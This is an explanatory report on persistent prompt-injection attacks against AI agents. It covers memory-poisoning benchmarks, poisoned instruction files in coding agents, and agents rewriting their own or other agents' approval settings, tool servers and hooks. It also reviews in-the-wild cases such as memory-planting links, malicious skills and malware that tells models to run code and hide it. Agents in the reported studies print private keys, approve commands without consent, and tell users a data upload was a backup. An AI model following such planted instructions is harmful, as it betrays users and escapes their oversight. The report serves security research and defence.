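MemoryDojo, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, follows each planted memory through a sequence of tasks to measure how long its influence lasts, which tests with only one later session cannot do. The benchmark joins tasks from AgentDojo, an established test set for prompt injection, into 155 sequences of three to 60 sessions. In 93 sequences, all the tasks come from one domain: general office work, travel, banking or Slack messages. Another 31 mix the four domains, and the last 31 repeat the mixed sequences for users who already have a long conversation history.

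In the main tests, the attacker's text appears once, at the end of a tool result in the first session, and the attacker does nothing more after that. The attacker has a fixed goal in each domain, such as a ten-dollar transfer to a specific account or a recommendation for a specific hotel.

The table gives results for GPT-5.6-Luna with five open-source memory systems. "Runs" is the percentage of sequences in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal at least once after the first session. "Tasks" is the percentage of all later tasks in which it did so. Another language model revised the "optimised" text over several rounds for each memory system, using a separate practice environment.

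| Memory system | One domain, ordinary text: runs | Tasks | One domain, optimised text: runs | Tasks | Mixed domains with long history: runs | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 45.7 | 21.0 | 71.0 | 44.0 | 31.5 | 4.7 |
| Graphiti | 24.7 | 7.8 | 30.1 | 9.3 | 12.9 | 1.5 |
| Letta | 16.7 | 15.3 | 50.5 | 46.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 7.9 | 39.8 | 21.0 | 21.8 | 2.6 |
| Memora | 38.7 | 20.4 | 66.7 | 29.8 | 45.2 | 5.3 |

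In the one-domain sequences, the attack later succeeded in 14.5 to 45.7 per cent of runs after a single exposure to ordinary text, and optimised text raised this to between 30.1 and 71.0 per cent. Optimisation often helped most at the last stage, after the agent had retrieved the text. Letta already stored the ordinary text almost every time. Optimisation raised retrieval only from 65 to 72 per cent of later tasks, but it raised the share of retrievals that achieved the attacker's goal from 24 to 64 per cent.

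These runs help show whether a lasting attack is harder than a single theft. In 21 to 25 per cent of runs, the ordinary text achieved the attacker's goal in the session where the agent first read it. It was more likely to succeed at least once later than in that first session on A-MEM, Memora and Graphiti, but less likely on Letta and Mem0.

A run offers several later opportunities, but without optimisation the immediate attack was stronger on any one task. On all five systems, the optimised text succeeded in a larger share of later tasks than of first sessions, as expected given that the optimiser selected for later effects. An attacker who prepares for memory can apparently do better later than on first contact.

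The retrieval rate alone was a poor guide to harm. When Yang and colleagues tried the optimised text on a different model, GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta returned the planted content in every later task, but the agent acted on it in 15 per cent of them. With GPT-5.4-mini, Graphiti returned the content in 38 per cent of tasks, and the agent acted on it in 0.3 per cent of tasks.

In the mixed sequences, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 11 to 38 per cent of later tasks from the targeted domain, but in at most 6 per cent of tasks from other domains. On four systems, the planted memory's effect was weaker after 30 sessions than in the first ten. On Letta, it stayed at about 15 per cent of tasks, probably because Letta always keeps one part of its memory in the context.

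### When the memory is already full

Most of these sequences start with an empty memory, which favours the attacker. For the long-history runs, Yang and colleagues first loaded between 38 and 62 harmless recorded conversations. The systems still stored the attacker's text about as often, but it now had to compete with other memories for retrieval. Memora returned the planted content in 44 per cent of later tasks, down from 74 per cent in the same mixed sequences without a history. On Letta the share fell from 56 to 8 per cent, and the attack no longer succeeded in any later task.

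In these runs with Memora, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in only 5.3 per cent of later tasks, but it did so at least once in 45.2 per cent of runs. Each run had about 21 tasks after the first. These percentages correspond to roughly 138 successes in 2,600 later tasks, spread over 56 of 124 runs, or an average of two or three successes per affected run. Many tasks were also unlikely to trigger the planted text, because its goal belonged to only one of four domains.

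The two figures apply to different goals. An attacker who needs only one fraudulent transfer has nearly an even chance of getting it from a single exposure. One who wants a copy of every invoice is much less likely to succeed, because the planted text usually stays inactive. For the same reason, a defender who checks a single later task on an affected system will probably find nothing wrong.

An attacker can avoid competition from harmless memories by tying the planted memory to an unusual phrase. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave personal, medical and financial agents 2,000 harmless memories each, then planted one poisoned entry through conversation. Computer optimisation made the phrase look like a name, because memory systems tend to copy names exactly when they rewrite other text. It also made the embeddings of text containing the phrase close to each other and far from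 those of other text.

The agents gave the attacker's answer to 77 to 95 per cent of questions containing the phrase when tested on three memory systems that rewrite what they store. Two earlier attacks, AgentPoison and MINJA, reached at most 31 per cent on the same systems, because the rewriting often dropped or altered the planted memories. The new attack also remained effective when Wang and colleagues increased the number of harmless memories to 7,000.

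All of these rates assume that the phrase appears in the user's question. In a shared workspace, another member could type it, or an attacker could hide it in a document that the user later asks about. The study does not measure how often either would happen, so its 95 per cent rate cannot be compared with a rate for ordinary requests. Gao and colleagues used the name MemPoison for a different study in July 2026. Yang and colleagues describe that study as being about entries that pass a check when stored and become harmful only in combination or after a later trigger.

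### Instruction files in coding agents

Coding agents read some of their memory from instruction files such as CLAUDE.md. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when these files already contain an attacker's instruction. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer and ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in it, each with two models.

One planted instruction told the agent to make new code print the user's private login key, under the pretext of a licence audit. Another required an outdated software package with known security flaws, and a third promoted a particular credit card. The user then asked for something ordinary, such as a new search algorithm or advice on everyday spending. The table gives the number of successes in ten trials.

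| Model | Print the private key | Install the flawed package | Promote the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 8 | 10 |

Each instruction was in a different file, so the columns reflect the file as well as the goal and are not directly comparable. Within a column, results differ greatly between models. The two stronger models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, never printed the key, but both usually installed the package, which looked like a normal project requirement.

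Ten trials are few, however. An attack with a true success rate of 20 per cent would fail all ten about one time in nine. GPT-5.2 accepted the instruction to install the package but did not run the installation itself, so its score of zero does not show caution. In one example, it copied the requirement into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace, and left the user to install the package.

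Gadgil and colleagues then repeated the attack after an unrelated session. The success rate of the key attack on Haiku rose from six in ten to ten in ten. Haiku had written the key-printing code into the project in the first session, and the researchers think it was less suspicious the second time because it found the same code already there. Cleaning the instruction file alone would not have removed the attacker's influence, because the agent's own code now carried it too.

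Some models refused a planted instruction but left it in place. Opus 4.7 never printed the key, but the instruction was still in its file at the end of all ten sequences. With the credit card, Opus typically identified the rule as a probable injection and asked the user whether to delete it. GPT-5.5 deleted the key instruction in eight of ten sequences and GPT-5.2 in all ten, and both wrote a security rule in its place. Leaving the decision to the user is reasonable, but it also leaves the instruction there for a later session, perhaps after the user has switched to a cheaper model.

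These rates cover only the last stage of the attack, because Gadgil and colleagues put the instructions directly into the files. In early trials, they tried to make the agents rewrite the files after reading outside content. They found this difficult but published no rates, so the study doesn't establish how often the whole attack would succeed.

### Limits of the tests

The users in all these tests are fictional, and none of them reviews the memory list, questions an unfamiliar address or corrects the agent. Pulipaka and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically test whether user review, correction or deletion would stop the attack. Some of their product imitations also rely on leaked or reconstructed system prompts. The write rate changed so much between setups that an error in those prompts could affect the results considerably.

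Language models did much of the scoring. The judge used by Pulipaka and colleagues agreed with human reviewers in 97.5 per cent of cases when scoring agent actions. Agreement was looser on the four-point scale for conversations, with a weighted kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Errors of this size hardly affect an 80 per cent rate but could account for much of a 2 per cent rate. They are less of a problem for MemoryDojo's final outcomes, because an agent either requests a transfer to the attacker's account or does not. MemoryDojo still depends on a model to recognise rewritten versions of the attacker's text in memory.

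The histories are also short. The longest MemoryDojo sequence has 60 tasks, and Torres and colleagues tested assistants with memories from five simulated days. A real assistant may collect memories for years. Having more memories would probably make an ordinary planted one less likely to be retrieved for any given task, but longer use also gives it more chances to be retrieved. None of the studies measures dwell time in days or weeks of real use.

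Developers have since released newer models than most of those tested, and there is no simple way to predict from the results how these would perform. GPT-5.5 protected the private key better than GPT-5.2 but promoted the credit card in every trial. It was also more likely than GPT-5.4 to act on a false preference. The setup around a model can also change the write rate from 97 per cent to 3 per cent, so a company could make its product much safer or much more vulnerable without changing the model.

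## How can one injection change what an agent is allowed to do?

An injection can change an agent's permissions if the agent can edit the file that stores them. In the summer of 2025, researchers did this to three coding tools, GitHub Copilot, Amp and AWS Kiro, and the developers fixed all three within weeks. An injection can also make one agent edit another agent's settings, or take advantage of an earlier approval that covers something the user never saw. Nearly all the evidence concerns coding agents, because they are built to edit files and their own settings are stored in files.

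### Six kinds of trust list

The table lists the main kinds. A tool server is a separate program that gives the agent extra tools, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

| Trust list | What the harness does with it | What a hostile change achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Approved commands | Runs matching commands without a prompt | The agent can run the attacker's commands unseen |
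| Automatic approval | Skips the prompts for most or all tools | The agent can use any of those tools without the user's consent |
| Tool servers | Starts each listed program and offers its tools to the model | The attacker's program runs on the user's machine |
| Hooks | Runs a script at set moments, such as before each tool call | The attacker's script runs repeatedly |
| Trusted folders | Lets a project's own tasks and settings take effect | A stranger's project runs as if the user had checked it |
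| Trusted senders | Accepts instructions from listed people or accounts | The attacker can give the agent orders directly |

An approved command runs only when the model calls it, but the harness starts tool servers and hooks automatically, so an attacker who adds one may not need the model to do anything else.

Whether a folder is trusted determines whether other settings take effect at all. In Microsoft's code editor VS Code, a user can open an unfamiliar project in a restricted mode. According to GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, this mode stops the project's tasks from running automatically, limits some settings and disables some extensions, including Copilot's chat.

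Trusted senders matter most for agents that deal with several people. In the *Agents of Chaos* case studies, for example, each agent has an owner and its own email account, and other people and agents can contact it. A list of trusted people counts as a trust list here only if the harness checks who sent a message. In the help-desk example, the note that Bob has administrator access was memory, because only the model read it.

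### Why a changed setting outranks a planted memory

A planted memory has to be stored, retrieved and followed. A changed setting requires the model to comply only once, in the session where the agent edits the file. After that, the harness loads and applies the file whenever it starts. The entry isn't shortened by a summariser and doesn't have to match a search based on the user's request. Safety training doesn't weaken it either, because the model isn't involved in applying it. In the invoice example, a better model might follow the planted preference less often, but the attacker's address would stay on the list of approved recipients.

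When the harness runs the attacker's code, an attack can succeed whichever model the agent uses. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, tested this on OpenClaw and two related agents, NemoClaw and SeClaw, with five models each. In 20 of their test tasks, an installed skill came with a plugin, a piece of code that the harness loads at start-up. The attack succeeded in all 20 tasks on OpenClaw and NemoClaw with every model, but failed in all 20 on SeClaw, which does not load such plugins. A plugin is not a setting, but the harness runs it much as it would run a listed tool server, without input from the model.

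### Agents that edit their own settings

Copilot's agent mode could create and change files in the open project without approval. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes how Johann Rehberger used this to take control of a developer's machine. Rehberger put an instruction in a source file. When the developer asked Copilot about that file, Copilot changed the project's settings to turn on automatic approval, an experimental feature that came with ordinary installations. The change took effect immediately, and Copilot ran a command without approval. The command opened a calculator in the basic demonstration, but in another, Copilot downloaded malware that connected the machine to a remote control server.

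VS Code let the user review each edit and choose to keep or undo it. But as GitHub explains, the edit was already on disk by then, so the "keep" button did nothing. Any part of the editor that watched the file for changes could act before the user did. A GitHub researcher exploited this delay by changing the command that starts a tool server. The editor reloaded its settings and opened the calculator before the researcher could respond.

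Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the problem and released a fix in August. Two other researchers, Markus Vervier and Ari Marzuk, had found it independently. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-53773 in the public catalogue of software flaws. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) lists a severity of 7.8 out of 10 and no known exploitation. GCVE, a vulnerability database, also lists Visual Studio 2022 as affected from version 17.14.0 until the fix in 17.14.12.

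Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, kept its list of approved commands in the user's personal settings, outside the project folder. This is usually safer because most agents can write only inside the project, but Amp could write elsewhere without approval. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* describes how an injected instruction could make Amp add commands to the approved list or add a new tool server, which Amp then started immediately. Rehberger found the flaw in early July 2025, and Sourcegraph fixed it within days of the report.

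Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon Web Services, had the same two weaknesses, but its settings files were inside the project. Rehberger reported them on 15 July 2025, the day Amazon released the product. According to Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*, Amazon had fixed them by 5 August, in version 0.1.42, without issuing a CVE number. Rehberger recommended that Kiro ask before writing files and that Amazon consider moving sensitive settings into the user's profile. The Amp case shows that moving a trust list protects it only if the agent cannot write to the new location.

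GitHub's repairs have a similar limit. VS Code stopped its agent from editing files outside the project, which blocks the researcher's attack on the user's personal settings. Rehberger's attack changed a file inside the project, so this restriction doesn't block it. For that, GitHub was already testing a prompt that appears before the agent edits configuration files.

None of these reports gives a success rate or follows a changed setting into a later session. The setting would stay in its file until somebody removed it, so it is fair to infer a lasting effect, but how long such changes last in real use is unknown. The injections also did not always work. GitHub's researcher had to reword hostile instructions because models often ignored them at first. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed the best trained to resist, but even it could be "reliably tricked". Rehberger's version with invisible text was less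 reliable than the visible one.

An attacker who can run commands can also install ordinary malware, which may be a bigger problem than the changed setting because restoring the setting would not remove it.

### Agents that edit each other's settings

Many developers use two or more coding agents on the same project. In September 2025, Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* demonstrated an injection that made Copilot add a hostile tool server to Claude Code's settings. When the developer next opened Claude Code, it loaded the changed settings and ran the attacker's code. Claude Code could then change Copilot's settings.

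By that time, developers had begun to stop agents from changing their own settings without permission. Willison (2025) commented in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* that running several agents in one place makes unauthorised changes possible again. Rehberger reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which did not consider it severe enough for an immediate fix.

Six months later, Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, found that the method still worked between Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent would weaken the other's settings but generally refused a plain request to weaken its own, although Codex had complied with such a request only two minor versions earlier. The agents tended to recognise an attack when one file contained the plan for both changes, but not when each saw only the instructions for changing the other's settings.

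Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Kaplan compares it with an older trick on Windows computers, in which an intruder with few rights edits a start-up script and waits for an administrator to open a program that runs it. The changed settings likewise stay inactive after the injection until the developer starts the second agent, which may have wider permissions than the first.

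Codex's default sandbox, which restricted the files and network connections the agent could reach, did not prevent this. The sandbox protected Codex's own settings but left the rest of the project writable, including Claude Code's settings. Kaplan notes that organisations can impose central settings that project files cannot override, but they have to do so separately for each agent.

Kaplan tested mainly two agents and reports no success rates, so the experiment doesn't establish how common the weakness is. It does show that whether an agent refuses can depend on which settings it recognises as sensitive. Kaplan adds that such a refusal comes from the model's judgement, and that a better-worded injection might get past it.

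### Approvals that outlive what was approved

An attacker may not have to edit a trust list if the user has already added an entry the attacker can exploit. The code editor Cursor asked for approval when a shared project first listed a tool server, but still treated the entry as approved after its contents changed. In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) reported this flaw, which their company, Check Point, named MCPoison.

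An attacker with access to the project could add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace it with a harmful one. According to Check Point's *CVE-2025-54136*, Cursor would run the new version every time the colleague opened the project, with no further prompt. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) quotes Cursor's advisory, which described the result as "remote and persistent code execution". The flaw has a severity score of 7.2 out of 10.

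Check Point reported the flaw to Cursor on 16 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3, released on 29 July. Any change to an entry, even adding a single space, now requires fresh approval, according to Cyber Security News. The security company Tenable says nobody exploited the flaw before it was disclosed.

The MCPoison attacker needed permission to change the shared project, which a stranger who only controls a web page does not have. The attack did not require an injection or involve the model. But Cursor's advisory also mentions editing the file on the victim's own machine, and an agent that had followed an injection could have made the same change if it could write to that file.

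In MCPoison, the entry changed after it was approved. An approval can also be too broad from the start, as Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko showed with Claude Code in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (2025). They added a line to a skill that Anthropic had published for editing PowerPoint presentations, telling the agent to make a backup afterwards. The backup script uploaded the presentation to an outside server.

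The researchers then asked Claude Code to change a slide. Editing a slide normally involves Python commands, and whenever Claude Code asked for permission, the researchers chose "don't ask again". When the agent reached the upload script, which was also a Python command, the earlier approval usually covered it, so Claude Code uploaded the file without asking and told the user it had made a backup.

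The attacker in this case changed only the skill, and the user granted the permission in good faith for a different purpose. Schmotz and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the user does not read every line of the skill and its scripts, and chooses the lasting approval. They report no success rate. The same skill failed in Claude's web version, which blocked the upload because its network rules allowed connections only to software package services. The researchers then had the skill produce a link containing a password from the presentation, but the user would have had to open that link.

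GitHub found a related mistake in VS Code's list of trusted websites. The agent's page-reading tool used the list to decide when to ask for permission, although Microsoft had created it for another feature. The check also compared text without properly working out which site an address belonged to, so an attacker's address could pass if it contained a trusted name in the right place. GitHub's researcher used this to send a secret access token to an outside site without the tool asking for permission. After the fix, the tool no longer used the list and asked before opening any new address.

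### Twelve harnesses tested in 2026

The cases so far each involve one weakness in one product. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) searched more systematically in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, which studied 12 harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenClaw. They call the general problem context privilege escalation, in which an attacker's text moves from a less trusted or short-lived place to a more trusted or longer-lived one.

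They describe every source of text that a harness can load as a triple:

S_k = (s_k, ρ_k, σ_k)

Here s_k is the text itself. ρ_k is its role, the label that tells the model how much authority the text has, from tool output at the bottom to system instructions at the top. σ_k is its scope, which can be one session, one project or everything the user does. Text escalates when the agent copies it from source j to source k and either

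ρ_j < ρ_k (a higher role), or

σ_j < σ_k (a wider scope).

Text that an agent reads on a web page has little authority and lasts for one session. If the agent copies a sentence from the page into a project's instruction file, that sentence gains authority and persists into later sessions.

A higher role labels text as having priority over other text, but the harness does not enforce that priority, and the model may disregard the text. Configuration files matter more because they can contain both text for the model and rules for the harness. In Codex and Gemini CLI, for example, they list the permitted commands, specify where to look for tools, skills and memory files, and can include instructions that go directly into the context. One edit to such a file could therefore plant both an instruction and the permission to carry it out.

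Li and colleagues found that ten of the 12 harnesses let the agent change its own configuration file when the user had switched on automatic approval. The other two, Claude Code and Aider (an open-source coding agent), still asked first. Automatic approval lets the agent act without prompts, but the user may choose it for a single task, while the edited file also applies to later sessions. The edit can also add a tool server or a hook, which automatic approval alone does not.

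To look for other routes, the researchers built a program that combines a language model with fixed checks. It confirmed 282 sources of text across the 12 harnesses, 97 of them in configuration files. It then listed 1,761 possible paths from a lower source to a higher one. Of these, 940 raised only the role, 640 only the scope, and 181 both.

The program tested each path in two rounds. In the first, it placed an instruction in the lower source, ran the agent, and checked whether the instruction reached the higher source. It then deleted the original and started the agent again with an unrelated request, such as summarising the project. The attack counted as fully successful if the agent also carried out the planted instruction, which was harmless, such as printing a greeting. The table gives the results with GPT-5.5.

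| Harness | Paths tested | Instruction reached the higher source (%) | Agent also followed it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 468 | 48 | 47 |
| OpenCode | 246 | 80 | 60 |
| Goose | 244 | 97 | 71 |
| HERMES | 171 | 87 | 53 |
| Codex | 127 | 72 | 63 |
| Cline | 103 | 91 | 78 |
| Gemini CLI | 102 | 100 | 64 |
| Kimi CLI | 74 | 53 | 46 |
| Aider | 62 | 68 | 39 |
| Pi-mono | 58 | 67 | 66 |
| Qwen Code | 55 | 100 | 76 |
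| Claude Code | 51 | 88 | 75 |

Overall, the instruction reached the higher source on 1,315 of the 1,761 paths, and the agent followed it on 1,034. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were almost the same, at 1,284 and 1,028.

These are percentages of paths, so they don't measure an attacker's chance of success against a particular user. OpenClaw had the third-lowest percentage in the last column but the most working paths, 222, because it loads text from many places. The researchers consider their results a lower bound, since they used one simple template and an expert could write better instructions. But the percentages could also be too high for a real attack, because a model is more likely to print a greeting than to leak a password.

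The 75 per cent figure for Claude Code is little evidence of what a stranger's web page could achieve. Such a page normally enters the context as tool output, but all 15 of the sources that the program confirmed in Claude Code enter as system or user text, which the model already had some reason to trust. The researchers also built attacks by hand that started from outside content or third-party components. These worked on all 12 harnesses, but the researchers do not report how often.

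OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings. The developers of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have since released versions with protections against the attacks.

### Configuration tampering in OpenClaw and its relatives

Niu and colleagues tested permission changes more directly in June 2026. Ten of the 406 tasks in their benchmark, SafeClawArena, involve configuration tampering, in which a malicious skill weakens the agent's settings. Some skills make the agent run commands automatically instead of asking the user for approval. Others remove the login requirement or open the agent to the public internet, either of which could let strangers give it orders. A few create a scheduled job that keeps copying the user's files to an outside destination.

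None of the three agents locked its configuration against such edits. SeClaw, the version with the most security features, was immune to six of the ten tasks, but only because it lacks the settings they target. Without those settings, it is also somewhat less flexible for users.

The paper's text reports success rates for the ten tasks only as part of a group of 60 that also includes attacks on memory. The table shows the percentage of those 60 that succeeded.

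| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 78.3 | 80.0 | 41.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7 | 71.7 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.0 | 56.7 | 61.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3 | 40.0 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0 | 18.3 | 31.7 |

The average attack success rate is 55.7 per cent for OpenClaw and 45.3 per cent for SeClaw. Leaving out the six impossible tasks raises SeClaw's average to about 50 per cent, so roughly half of its lead comes from having fewer settings to attack. SeClaw's extra protections greatly helped the two GPT models, but the other three models did worse on it than on OpenClaw. The researchers suggest that Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse because SeClaw's more structured tools have required fields, which the model filled with real passwords it would otherwise have left out.

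The choice of model clearly affects whether the agent follows the skill and makes the edit. Opus 4.6 on OpenClaw blocked nine in ten of these attacks. But the configuration tasks assume that the user or the agent has already installed the malicious skill. Agents are supposed to follow a skill's instructions, so the attacker starts from a better position than with a sentence in an email.

### Attempts at lasting change that failed

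Some evidence suggests that lasting changes are harder to cause than one-off actions. In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked Claude Code by hiding an instruction in a file the user had asked it to summarise. After each failure, a second model, Claude Opus 4.5, rewrote the instruction using a description of what had gone wrong. The researchers tried 39 disguises for each of nine goals, with up to ten versions of each disguise.

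The attack fully succeeded on all three goals that involved leaking information. It also succeeded on two of the three single-action goals, making a network request and calling a skill, but not on running a shell command. It did not fully succeed on any of the three that required a lasting change: writing to a file, creating a file and modifying the agent's memory. The paper describes all three as partial successes, although its summary scores are consistent with only two. Without the rewriting, the agent had ignored or detected these instructions.

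Trying up to 390 versions per goal is a serious effort, so the failures are some evidence that these goals are hard to achieve. Gadgil and colleagues had similar trouble getting Claude Code and Codex to rewrite their instruction files after reading outside content. An attacker who can get an agent to leak a secret may not be able to get it to change itself in a way that lasts.

The experiment is a weak test of trust lists, however, because none of the three goals was to change a permission setting. Claude Code was also running MiniMax-M2.1, not an Anthropic model, so the results may not apply to the product as most people use it. Chen and colleagues suggest that permission boundaries protected local commands better than outgoing requests, but their set-up approved every tool call automatically, which removed the user's chance to refuse and should have made the attacks easier. The resistance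 probably came from the model or from other parts of the harness, but the experiment does not show which.

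## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

Yes, but most of the evidence is of attempts. In 2026, researchers found companies publishing links with instructions for AI assistants to remember those companies as trusted sources. They also found criminals distributing malware that adds hooks to coding agents' settings. The main reports rarely show what happened on a particular user's agent, and none traces a loss to a planted memory.

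Field reports can prove an attempt, a foothold or harm. An attempt is text or code, found in real use, that would create a foothold if it worked. A confirmed foothold is a changed memory or setting on a real user's agent. Confirmed harm is a loss that resulted when an agent acted on such a change. Summaries of these cases often describe attempts as if they had caused harm.

### Links that ask an assistant to remember a company

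Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. This works because most major assistants accept a prompt as part of a web address. Microsoft (2026), in *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, found that some of these prompts also tell the assistant to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source, or to recommend it first. The most aggressive ones add whole paragraphs of marketing copy.

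Here the instruction arrives as the user's own message, so the assistant has less reason to distrust it than in the attacks on ChatGPT and Bedrock, where it was hidden in a page that the agent read. A provenance record would probably list the user as the source.

Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies. They give the figures as "over 50" prompts and 14 industries in the introduction to their post, but as 50 prompts and "more than a dozen" industries in the detailed account. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked the links. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, misreports the 50 prompts as "over 50 companies".

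All 31 were real businesses, including health and finance sites and one security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools such as CiteMET, which provides ready-made code for adding the buttons to a website. Sellers promote such tools as a way to "build presence in AI memory". The prompt engineer behind CiteMET replied that "remember" was never meant to be coercive (De Wet, *Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild*, 2026), but visitors who wanted a summary had not asked for a lasting preference.

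The only stored memory in Microsoft's post comes from a demonstration with a fictional website. The Decoder describes a screenshot of the entry, which is dated 29 January 2026 and records the site as the user's preferred source of productivity advice. At least one assistant therefore accepted such a link at that time. The demonstration doesn't show that any of the 31 companies planted a memory in a customer's assistant, or that a planted preference changed a recommendation.

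Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The post also includes a hypothetical example in which a finance chief commits millions to a supplier because of a poisoned memory. The study is good evidence that businesses try to plant memories, but it doesn't show how often they succeed.

### Malicious skills and memory files

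Malicious skills give an attacker a more direct route than a link. The security company Snyk (2026) scanned 3,984 skills from two public collections, ClawHub and skills.sh, for its ToxicSkills study. Reviewers confirmed 76 malicious payloads, and eight of the malicious skills were still available when Snyk published the results on 5 February. The figure of 1,467 "malicious payloads" in the study's headline is the number of skills with any security flaw, including careless handling of passwords.

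The study contains little evidence about memory. Snyk advises users to check two OpenClaw files, SOUL.md and MEMORY.md, because malicious skills can alter them. It does not report how many skills, if any, did so, and it does not assume that every malicious skill compromised somebody.

A separate article by Snyk makes the stronger claim that attackers "targeted" the two memory files in a campaign on ClawHub from 27 to 29 January. The campaign used 335 skills to deliver AMOS, a program that steals data. "Targeted" could mean copying the files or rewriting them. Snyk says the attack could permanently change the agent's behaviour, and that thousands of users had "potentially" installed malicious code.

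Later papers describe this evidence differently. Gadgil and colleagues cite ToxicSkills as having documented a campaign in which skills poisoned both files. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) is closer to what Snyk reported, crediting the company with identifying the method and advising users to inspect the files. It also explains that removing a malicious skill may not be enough, because anything the skill wrote to an instruction file stays there.

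*ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 OpenClaw skills, identifies 49 as likely to be malicious and names one that puts attacker-controlled content into the agent's memory. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) confirmed 131 malicious skills, including some that plant further hidden skills to keep the attacker's access. Others register the agent with an outside server that can send it commands. Attackers have therefore published skills designed to give them lasting access, but a published skill doesn't compromise an agent until someone installs it.

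Most malicious skills use a simpler method. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 703 of them from ClawHub accounts. In 86.3 per cent, the skill claimed to need another program, which was malware, and led the agent to install it. Two accounts had published 81 per cent of the collection, mostly for a single campaign to steal cryptocurrency, so the 703 skills came from far fewer independent attackers. Only a small share of the skills attacked the agent's own controls, such as what it runs at the start of a session or which instructions it puts first.

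Guo and colleagues found almost no prompt injection in these skills, whereas Snyk found it in 91 per cent of its confirmed malicious samples. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Snyk counts deceptive instructions outside a skill's stated purpose, which could include a false demand to install a program. Guo and colleagues classify most such demands separately, as impersonation of a trusted program.

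### Malware that edits an agent's settings

Developers routinely install packages, ready-made pieces of code, from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A malicious package can run its own program during installation and change an agent's settings without the agent doing anything.

Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (July 2026) described this behaviour in Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that spreads by itself), and a variant called Miasma. The malware searches the developer's home folder for the settings of AI coding tools. In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, it adds a hook that runs the malware at the start of every session. It leaves existing hooks in place, so everything appears to work as before. Each time it runs, the malware collects passwords and access tokens. It uses stolen GitHub tokens to spread to other repositories.

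Ordinary malware makes this change, and no model is tricked, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would give no protection.

For Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot, the worm instead adds text to their instruction files, directing the model to run the malware and not mention it to the user. Ordinary malware again plants the foothold, but this time the foothold activates only if the model follows those instructions. Tenable does not report how often the models complied.

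Datadog, another security company, reports a similar case in which three malicious npm packages installed hooks in Claude Code that ran whenever a developer reopened an affected project. Datadog also describes the Contagious Interview campaign, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download malicious projects and mark them as trusted. Once a project was trusted, VS Code ran a task from it. The attackers exploited this trust list by deceiving developers rather than a model.

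These campaigns provide better evidence of real footholds than anything published about planted memories. Tenable was analysing live malware with working code for adding hooks, so some developers' agents probably acquired them. But Tenable does not report the number of infected machines or measure dwell time. The harm is also hard to attribute to the hook, because the malware was already running and could steal passwords before it changed the agent's settings.

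Reports about the TrapDoor campaign show how easy it is to overstate the agent's role. The Hacker News (2026) reports that TrapDoor spread more than 34 malicious packages across npm, PyPI and Crates.io (the Rust registry), with activity starting on 22 May. It quotes the security company Socket as saying the packages were meant to steal passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other secrets from developers. Several npm packages had a script that searched for credentials and checked whether AWS and GitHub tokens worked.

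The OECD's *TrapDoor Malware Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Steal Crypto and Credentials* (2026), another AI-generated entry, reports that the malware used prompt injection against Claude and Cursor, "enabling theft" of credentials and wallet data. Such an injection would count as an attempt. But the packages' own script could look for credentials without the assistants, so a theft by TrapDoor would not by itself show that an assistant had followed an injected instruction.

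### Injections on the public web

Two studies searched for injections across the public web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as instructions to ignore earlier instructions, then checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

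They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Searches of Censys and Shodan, which scan for machines connected to the internet, raised the total to 15,387. The table shows the purposes they identified. One injection can have several purposes, so the counts add up to more than the total.

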